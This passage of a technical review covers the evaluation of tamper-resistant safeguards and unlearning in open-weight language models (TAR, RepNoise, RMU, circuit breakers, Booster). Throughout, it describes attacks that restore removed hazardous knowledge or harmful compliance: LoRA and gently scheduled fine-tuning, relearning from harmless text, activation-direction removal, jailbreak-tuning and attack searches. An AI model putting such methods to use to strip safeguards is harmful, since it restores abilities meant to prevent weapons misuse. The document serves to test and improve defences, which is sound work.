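An attacker would choose the attack that reaches 68%, which closes about 94% of the gap between the defended model and the original, so the 35.2% average over all 26 attacks makes the defence look more successful than it is. The average also depends on which attacks the testers included. If LoRA had made up half of the tests, the average would have been about 49% for the same model. Qi and colleagues made this criticism of the preprint, where 20 of the 28 biology attacks varied the same approach on the same dataset and only two used LoRA. When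 judging security, they would put the two failures first, because a defence that fails against a tool the attacker may use has failed under its own threat model.

### A different prompt format

The first TAR checkpoint's weakness showed even without fine-tuning. In the usual WMDP-Bio procedure, the tester gives the model a question and four lettered options as plain text, then checks which of the four letters the model rates most probable as the next token. The first checkpoint scored no better than chance on this test. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format, which surrounds the user's message with special markers. The model now mostly replied in sentences instead of starting with an option letter, so they had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, identify the option each reply had chosen, counting replies that chose none as wrong. Accuracy was consistently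 above 45% with either method.

This experiment changed both the question format and how the answer was read. A smaller test kept the original letter-based scoring and added only a beginning-of-text marker, which raised the first checkpoint's accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%.

The second checkpoint did not have this weakness and scored between 24% and 28% in all four combinations of chat format and marker. Even so, a single low score is weak evidence of unlearning, because a model may fail to produce the right letter in one format but still be able to answer the question in words. Qi and colleagues suggest testing a few reasonable variations of the prompt before concluding that unlearning has worked.

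### Very large gradients in the first steps

Some attacks on TAR did fail. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient during fine-tuning. In two of the original attacks, one with no warm-up and one with 30 warm-up steps, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which damage the model too badly for the rest of the run to repair.

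A very large gradient at the start of training produces a very large first step unless the learning rate is very small, and a long warm-up keeps it small at that point. With the longer warm-up and a gradual decline in the learning rate afterwards, the jump in the loss largely disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero. Qi and colleagues designed this attack after seeing the plots, so it is adaptive, although mild in that it uses only ordinary training settings.

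One part of the explanation remains a suspicion. Qi and colleagues showed that the instability occurs when the attack fails and that an attack without the instability succeeds, but they did not measure the damage to the weights directly. The attacks used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a large gradient need not produce an equally large change in the weights.

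Other results fit their account. In the published TAR paper, the two attacks with a very low learning rate, which also keeps the first steps small, reached 60% and 61%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that all six simulated attackers used to train the biology model started at their full learning rate, with no warm-up. TAR's training therefore never penalised a model for being vulnerable to an attacker whose first steps are small.

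The developers interpret the resistance differently. In one of their test attacks, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for roughly the first 200 steps, which they take as clear evidence that the training objective works as intended. The two interpretations are compatible, because a model could satisfy the objective either by losing the hazardous knowledge or by keeping it but ceasing to work when someone fine-tunes it abruptly. The success of the gentler attack suggests that training produced the second kind of model.

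Researchers met this problem earlier in image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture can calculate the gradient, which is how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, and then alter the pixels slightly to raise the loss. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attacker, for example by adding a step that has no meaningful gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. The standard attack then fails, but pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by approximating the missing gradient. Qi and colleagues cite two well-known papers on the failure of such defences: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both, as well as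 the re-evaluation of TAR.

TAR closely resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, with two differences. An attacker on an image classifier changes the input, while an attacker on TAR changes the model. A masked gradient is also often useless to the attacker, whereas TAR's gradients appear to be usable as long as the first steps are small. But both defences block the usual route to a harmful result and leave other routes open. A test that uses only the usual route will therefore overestimate the defence, and adding more tests of the same kind will not correct the error. For example, the eighteen failed attacks on TAR were little guide to how a LoRA attack would perform.

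### Recovery from harmless text

Qi and colleagues also asked whether the two defences had removed any information from the models. They argue that if a model has truly lost some information, fine-tuning on text without that information should not bring it back.

The re-evaluation of RepNoise used two datasets of 100 examples each, neither of which contained a harmful question. One gave the model a new, obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples, the defended model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions, as measured on BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench (450 harmful instructions in 45 categories). A hundred harmless examples cannot have taught the model the contents of its harmful answers, so most of that information must have survived the noise that was meant to remove it.

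For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on text from the retain set with the gentler learning-rate schedule, and WMDP-Bio accuracy again largely recovered. This result needs a little more care because the retain text came from biology-related documents that Tamirisa and colleagues had collected. They had used a language model to sort the documents, putting cellular biology in the forget set and everything else in the retain set. Sorting errors, or facts from neighbouring subjects, could have helped the attacked model answer some of the questions. Tamirisa and colleagues saw no such recovery when they fine-tuned on economics texts, but they also used a much lower learning rate than Qi and colleagues.

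However, with some settings and seeds, fine-tuning the biology checkpoint on biology text also restored its accuracy on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology documents are not a plausible source of knowledge about cybersecurity, so the model more likely had the knowledge all along, and fine-tuning undid whatever kept the model from using it. Qi and colleagues therefore advise caution with the word "unlearning" and recommend fine-tuning on unrelated data as a routine check of claims of unlearning.

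### Damage to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues measured how much TAR's knowledge safeguard degraded the model mainly with MMLU. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests. The figures in the table are percentages, except for MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10. In the last two rows, a higher figure means the model complied with more harmful requests.

| Test | Undefended model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
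|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
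| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The form of the two tests probably explains much of the contrast between the MMLU and GSM8K results. In MMLU the tester only compares the probabilities of four letters, while in GSM8K the model has to write out a solution. The TAR models often produced nonsense after a few words, which a multiple-choice benchmark could hardly have revealed. The developers of another defence, Booster, had noticed a similar collapse in TAR's checkpoints.

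The figures also make TAR look better than it would be for an ordinary user. Qi and colleagues ran most of the tests with and without the marker for the beginning of a text, and reported the better result. For the second checkpoint, the better format varied from test to test. It scored zero on programming with the marker, but its conversation score fell from 5.3 to 2.3 without it. A user would have to pick one format and accept its lower scores on some tests. The undefended model's scores changed much less between formats.

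The second checkpoint was also worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions with the help of GPT-4o, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none would be useful for making a weapon. The second checkpoint often answered with a jumble of code fragments and words from several languages. They measured the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher for less probable text, so it is usually high for garbled text. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR checkpoint and 16.4 for the second. Cleaning the training data had removed the weakness that prompts could exploit, but the resulting model could no longer reliably discuss biology.

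TAR also weakened the model's ordinary refusals, as the last two rows of the table show. Qi and colleagues think the additional training may have made the model forget part of its earlier refusal training. A developer who used TAR to restrict knowledge of biological weapons would therefore have released a model that complied more readily with other harmful requests, even before anyone tampered with it.

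The defence's partial successes should be judged alongside these losses, because it is easy to make a model resist misuse by making it useless. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves insist that any evaluation must consider general ability too. Few developers would want to release a model that solves 5% of school mathematics problems when the original solved 74%. An evaluation that used only MMLU would miss this, and TAR would look usable despite a considerable loss of ability.

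### How far the findings extend

The re-evaluation covers two defences on two models that are now old, and only the biology version of TAR. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that other defences might or might not share the same faults, and that further work could improve these two. The results therefore refute particular claims about particular checkpoints but do not prove that tamper-resistance is impossible.

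TAR's developers have a reasonable reply to part of the criticism. The repeated attacks ran for 1,000 steps, which is within the preprint's claim but beyond the hundreds of steps claimed in the published paper, so the variation between seeds does not refute the narrower claim. Qi and colleagues also measured accuracy only after the full 1,000 steps, which leaves it uncertain how well their gentler schedule would do in 500. But the developers' own results count against the narrower claim, because the attacks that reached 60% or more with LoRA or a low learning rate all stopped at 500 steps.

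Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. Someone who tries one common recipe and gives up may well fail. A more persistent attacker seems to need only a few more runs, or a change of settings that takes no extra computing. RepNoise protected poorly even against accidental removal, since 100 harmless examples were enough to largely undo it.

Qi and colleagues still see a use for safeguards in the weights, even when developers keep the weights secret. They point out that closed weights can leak, as Microsoft's Windows source code and Sony Pictures' internal files did, and a durable safeguard would then still offer some protection. Their evidence shows that neither RepNoise nor TAR, in the form its developers released, could be relied on to provide that protection.

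## Recovering knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

Fine-tuning on harmless text brought back much of the knowledge that TAR's training had targeted, which suggests that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Researchers have found the same with ordinary unlearning methods, which are not designed to resist fine-tuning.

When a model fails a test on a subject after unlearning, the knowledge may have been removed from its weights, or it may still be there but suppressed in the model's answers. The difference matters most when the weights are open. An attacker can easily reverse suppression, often without any hazardous text, but to restore removed knowledge they must find the missing material and train the model on it.

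Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose instead that it dated from 1949, and that a model had learned this from its training text. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody could tell from the weights afterwards which of the two years the model had learned. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method:

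I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, as in the argument for RepNoise, but here it concerns the weights themselves and not the representation of one text.

A low score on WMDP-Bio can't establish that unlearning has removed knowledge from a model, because suppressing the knowledge can also produce a low score. Even so, *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning for AI agents, observes that unlearning methods that edit the weights assume a test on held-out questions is enough to show what knowledge remains.

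### The wrapper account

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) offers an early explanation of suppression. The work is dated and its models were tiny, but their size made it possible to see what fine-tuning had changed. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to count a given letter in strings, and that letter was almost always a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b always appeared one more time than a.

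The fine-tuned model was still counting occurrences of a and had learned to add one, so it did well on strings where this gave the right answer and badly on others. If f is the original ability and g the small change, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues called g a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the original behaviour. A higher learning rate sometimes altered the underlying ability too, so gentle fine-tuning commonly, but not always, produces a wrapper.

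A second experiment compared models trained to suppress knowledge with a model that had never learned it. Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop using twists. As a control, they trained another model on stories without twists. After one version of the fine-tuning, 12% of the model's stories had a twist, the same as for the control, so the two would have scored equally on a test of their output. The researchers then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

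Fast relearning is therefore evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but only if the model relearns it faster than a model that never had it. Creating that control for a large language model would mean repeating the pretraining without the knowledge, so later researchers needed other ways to rule out that their attacks had simply taught the model the answers.

### Relearning from related but harmless text

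One way to recover unlearned knowledge is to fine-tune the model on text that doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs of general knowledge from public articles, after checking that these contained no direct answer to any test question. They tested the models on 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and a language model rated the replies from 1 to 10.

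Gradient ascent, one of the unlearning methods, raises the loss on the forget set. It reduced the average rating to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2, close to the original model's rating. When Hu and colleagues also used LoRA for the unlearning, three methods gave ratings between 1 and 1.7 on Zephyr-7B. Relearning raised all three to between 5.1 and 5.2, compared with 5.9 originally. Another model rated the answers for relevance and usefulness, so the ratings are better evidence that the relearned model addresses the subject again than that its answers are correct.

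A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how fine-tuning on text that omits unlearned information can still restore it. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of this training restored it in every test. With three repetitions, the pair returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never returned. Unlearning had made each name less probable without breaking the association between them, so restoring the first name also restored the second.

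In the same toy setting, fine-tuning on gibberish recovered the pair in only 9% of tests, and fine-tuning on lists of women's names recovered it in 20%. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better with related text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared subject matter plays only a limited role, and attributes relearning to shared sentence structure instead. If the forget set repeats a few rigid patterns, harmless text with the same patterns can reverse the unlearning. Breaking up the patterns before unlearning consistently suppressed this kind of recovery in its experiments, but that result does not cover an attacker who has hazardous text.

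Hu and colleagues found that the further they took the unlearning, the harder it was to reverse. With RMU, they easily recovered answers to multiple-choice questions but not the model's ability to complete sentences on the subject. A recovered WMDP-Bio score may therefore overstate how useful the attacked model has become.

### Recovery without changing the weights

Related articles could still help a model work out some answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) largely ruled out this explanation by using very little text or none. They attacked three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model released by the method's developers. The team trained the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats hazardous answers as rejected examples and trains the model away from them. For comparison,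 they trained the third with DPO to refuse questions on the same subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio, and the table gives the protected versions' scores.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
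| Removing one direction from each layer's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Placing an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting up to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Ten examples of permitted text cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions. The result of removing directions is even harder to attribute to teaching, because the weights did not change. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations of the original and the unlearned model on hazardous text, then removed that direction while the unlearned model was running. The RMU model then scored as well as the original. This version of the attack requires the original model, which a real attacker may not have, so it is better evidence about what the weights contain than about what an attacker could do.

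Reading the RMU model's internal states would not have revealed the knowledge either. Łucki and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to try to decode the answers from every layer, and the best layer reached only 31.8% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the original model. Information can thus be present in the weights even though neither the outputs nor the intermediate activations show it in ordinary use.

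NPO resisted attacks better than RMU, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous knowledge for all three methods. They concluded that unlearning is not fundamentally different from refusal training, because the same attacks defeat both. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, still calls their study the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning. Some developers now use the study's attacks to test their own methods, as in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026).

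### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test using facts that are independent of each other, so even extensive fine-tuning on some of them can't teach a model the rest. One of their datasets pairs twentieth-century events with their years, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain (1975) and the release of the arcade game Pac-Man (1980).

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn both facts, along with several hundred others. The tester fine-tunes the model on the date of the coronation and many other dates, but not on Pac-Man's, then asks when Pac-Man came out and offers four years to choose from. The date of a coronation carries no information about an arcade game, so a model without the knowledge would have to guess and be right about 25% of the time. If the model scores far above 25% over many such questions, the answers must already have been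 in its weights, and the fine-tuning only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

In the experiments, the tester trained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. Deeb and Roger then calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the two accuracies were 72% and 80%, for instance, the recovery rate would be 90%. Even perfect removal would give a rate of about 31% in this example, because a model that guesses is still right a quarter of the time.

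They tested three methods on Llama-3-8B: RMU, training on incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They used the dates, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP with about three quarters of the questions removed to avoid overlap. Whenever the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other subjects, the recovery rate was at least 88%. They could still recover most of the dates when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, so the need to preserve other abilities did not explain the failure.

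Deeb and Roger also checked their test on a model that they knew still contained the unlearned facts. They taught it the birth years of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the years by changing only the second half, so those years were still stored in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

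The exception in their results also involves invented birthdays. When they taught a model these facts by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, not far above guessing. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the facts were independent. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are learned more superficially and are easier to remove than those from pretraining. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more durable than it would be on hazardous knowledge, which models normally acquire in pretraining.

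The test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone, because if a method hid each fact separately, training on some would not reveal the others. The test also works only for facts. A skill such as programming does not divide into independent pieces, and the ability to carry out a complicated laboratory procedure probably doesn't either.

### Tampering as a measuring instrument

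These studies covered a few methods each. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added the public TAR model, for a total of 65 models, and attacked all of them in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or the weights. They also calculated an unlearning score for each model before the attacks:

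score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model has only chance accuracy on hazardous biology and has lost nothing else. The table shows the best checkpoint from six of the methods.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
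| Circuit breakers | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

By the usual standard, circuit breakers had unlearned the subject almost perfectly, even under prompt attacks. But fine-tuning restored the model's accuracy to within five percentage points of the original's 70%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Some of these attacks used text from the forget set, so they rule out new learning less strictly than Deeb and Roger's test does, but so few examples could hardly have taught the model so much.

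In Che and colleagues' tests, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the accuracy of TAR models by more than 10 points. Qi, Wei and colleagues had broken TAR with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than Che and colleagues allowed. Che and colleagues called the models' resistance unremarkable because their writing was not fluent. They scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

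Che and colleagues also wanted to use tampering to learn about models that nobody will tamper with. Someone who tests a model with prompts can report only the worst behaviour they found, and users may later find worse. Testers can't try every prompt, because there are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Fine-tuning can help in the way that engineers test a building's design under heavier loads than they expect it to bear. If a few steps of fine-tuning recover little of the removed knowledge, an undiscovered prompt will probably recover little too.

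The data mostly support this. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or exceeded it on 60 models. Milder tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on harmless text, was useful for prediction because its success tended to rise and fall with that of the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83.

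These are regularities in one family of models, not guarantees. In a parallel experiment on refusal, which covered only nine models, tampering attacks again tended to be stronger than prompts, but their success was not clearly correlated with the prompts' success. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also reports that relearning damaged the unlearned models it tested substantially more than prompt attacks did. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can therefore learn something from tampering with the model, even if the weights never leak.

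### Unlearning methods designed to resist relearning

Several groups have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, first showed that one pass over 20 to 60 forget-set examples could undo NPO. They then looked for weights at which unlearning would survive any small change. In their formulation, ℓ_f is low when the model has unlearned the forget set, ℓ_r is low when its other abilities are intact, and δ is the attacker's change to the weights, with size at most ρ:

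min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of [ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λℓ_r(θ)]

The attacker chooses the most damaging δ, and the developer chooses the weights θ that make this damage as small as possible. TAR has a similar aim but simulates the attack step by step. Fan and colleagues use a shortcut called sharpness-aware minimisation, which assumes that the worst small change points straight along the gradient. The forget term then becomes approximately:

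ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The second part penalises steep slopes, so training favours a flat region where moving the weights a short distance barely changes the unlearning loss. Fan and colleagues report that this consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, and also helped against jailbreaks. But the guarantee covers only weight changes smaller than ρ, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved further.

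A later test of the sharpness-aware method by another group was less favourable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that both this method and ordinary ones separate the representations of forbidden and permitted text mainly along the dominant components, the directions in which the representations vary most. Relearning easily reverses these changes. The paper proposes a method that also uses the minor components, and reports that changes there largely survive an attack. That result comes from the method's developers and needs outside testing, as the sharpness-aware method did.

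Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the wrapper account. They suppose that ordinary unlearning installs a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so an attacker who disables it by retraining the model on a few facts recovers the rest. Their method instead installs several inhibitors in stages. The developer divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The developer then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. An attacker who retrains the model on B should disable the inhibitors that cover B but leave the first one, which covers only A.

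In a small classification task, retraining on part B of the unlearned material after ordinary unlearning restored accuracy on part A from 2% to 93%. With layered unlearning, accuracy on A reached only 30%, but retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%. Qian and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they applied layering to RMU on Zephyr-7B. An attacker with material from the first part can recover more of the rest than one who has only the last part.

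They also found a stronger attack on their own method, which was to fine-tune the model on ordinary text about the subject instead of the multiple-choice questions used in most of their tests. After this kind of training on the later parts, the layered RMU model recovered an average of 10 percentage points more of the earlier parts. Some resistance remained, but an attacker would probably use ordinary text because it is easier to find than test questions.

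Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, departs further from ordinary unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first tests an idealised case, in which a model that has the unwanted knowledge is trained to imitate one that never encountered it. A few steps of fine-tuning could undo even this, so a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge that it still retains. But when a model with random initial weights was trained to imitate an unlearned model, it learned the wanted abilities without the unwanted ones. It had no unwanted knowledge to begin with, and the unlearned model's outputs did not pass any on.

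Retraining a large model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then trains that copy to imitate the unlearned model. The noise destroys part of what the weights stored, and the imitation rebuilds the abilities the developer wants to keep. They report that this made unlearning more robust on WMDP as well as in simpler settings. Of the three approaches, distillation addresses the cause most directly, because it discards old weights instead of suppressing the knowledge further. However, the evidence for UNDO still comes only from its developers.

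## Attack sweeps and the newer defences

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review first circulated in 2025, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast developers' claims of durability with the weaker results of outside tests. They count the developers' claims in training examples and the outside results in steps. They also say that ordinary safety training and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps.

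Part of the gap therefore comes from the units. A step uses a whole batch of examples. At a batch size of 64, 10,000 examples make about 156 steps, fewer than the several hundred that outside testers found the best defences could withstand. Hossain and colleagues, citing the preprint of the review, give both figures in steps, which may exaggerate the gap. The contrast is clearer for TAR, because its developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and later reduced the claim to hundreds.

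### Why self-testing overstates durability

Even when results are reported in the same units, a developer's own tests are likely to overstate durability. Trying another attack can only worsen the worst recorded result or leave it unchanged, and developers who hope their defence will succeed have little reason to keep looking for the most damaging attack.

Attackers also have the advantage of acting last, because they receive the finished model and adjust the attack to suit it. Before that, the developer adjusts the defence until it withstands a fixed list of attacks, which often resemble the simulated attacks used in training. Casper and colleagues note that defences trained on simulated attacks each cover only a narrow class of attacks.

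Casper and colleagues also question how much requiring many fine-tuning steps would protect a model in practice, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data might be a more serious obstacle, but they consider it unclear whether attackers would have much trouble doing so.

### Forty attempts at every attack

Hossain and colleagues built the attacker's search into their benchmark, TAMPERBENCH. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including ones protected by TAR and by circuit breakers, and for these the team used weights released by the defences' developers.

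The tests used nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an innocent user might, and three fine-tune it on harmful data. Another three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts in a particular jailbreak style. The last disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

For every pair of a model and an attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. The team kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that the attack had not damaged the model too much. They measured damage with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge. If U(θ) is the model's score before the attack and U(θ′) its score afterwards, a trial counted only if:

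U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ)

A model that started at 0.45, for example, had to keep a score of at least 0.405. Without this rule, the search tends to select models that comply with every request but have lost much of their ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B after full-parameter fine-tuning had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model would probably be little help to someone planning serious harm, so its high StrongREJECT score would exaggerate the danger. The rule also gives fair credit to defences that make a model collapse under attack, because a collapsed model does not count as a successful attack.

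MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for other abilities. When an attack reduced the MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, scores for conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But the rule compares an attacked model only with the same model before the attack. If a defence has already badly damaged the model, the attacker only has to preserve the abilities that remain, so evaluators need to measure the defence's damage separately.

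Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but the other five malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. An attacker with time to tune the settings would therefore lose little by choosing one of the less effective attacks.

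The released defences made little difference. CRL, which extends circuit breakers by training the model to keep harmful and harmless representations apart, had a worst-case score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. It did somewhat better against harmless fine-tuning, where it lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five. However, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 0.45.

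TAR's score is low partly because the model did not give the letter of an option in 22% of its answers, often writing out the option's text instead. When a second language model judged the answers by their meaning, the score rose to only 0.24, so format did not cause most of the loss. Under the 10% rule, the TAR model needed to score only about 0.16 after an attack.

### Seven defences rebuilt

A defence might work better on a model other than the one whose weights were released. Hossain and colleagues therefore re-implemented seven defences with the default settings from the original papers and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then repeated the searches on the defended models. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over the malicious attacks.

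| Defence | Approach | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces what an attacker gains from a simulated harmful step | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CRL | Separates harmful from harmless representations | Same as Booster |
| RSN-Tune | Trains neurons linked to safety | Same as Booster |
| SDD | Makes harmful fine-tuning produce poor answers | Same as Booster |
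| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | Down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| CTRL | Curates the training data | At least 0.70 on the Llama models |
| T-Vaccine | Trains against disturbances in selected layers | At least 0.70 on the Llama models |

CTRL and T-Vaccine also reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. The drop may be due more to the re-implementation than to the methods. When Hossain and colleagues trained a model on CTRL's data mixture without its special curation, general ability collapsed in the same way. The T-Vaccine paper measured ability only after further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, so the model may not have been intended for use before that.

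### Booster against a weaker attacker

Several of these defences come from work on a milder threat. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, were concerned with companies that let customers fine-tune a model, where harmful examples may be a small part of a customer's data. Their method adds a penalty to ordinary safety training:

L_Booster = L_safety(θ) + λ[ℓ_h(θ) − ℓ_h(θ*)]

Here ℓ_h is the loss on harmful answers, and θ* stands for the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The bracketed term is the attacker's gain from that step, measured as the reduction in harmful loss. Keeping this gain small should make the early part of an attack less effective.

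Hossain and colleagues tested Booster and a version of TAR under conditions closer to these by weakening their LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. They searched for the strongest attack within these limits on the undefended model, then tuned each defence against it. They then searched for attacks on the tuned defences, both within the limits and at full strength.

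With tuning, Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. The team repeated the search after tuning, so this result does not depend on fitting the defence to one set of attack settings. But the benefit varied between models. On Llama-3-8B, Booster reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases.

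At full strength, the LoRA attack reached at least 0.82 against every configuration of both defences, tuned or not. But Booster can still offer real protection when the attacker can use only a few training steps and mostly harmless data, limits that a company selling fine-tuning can enforce.

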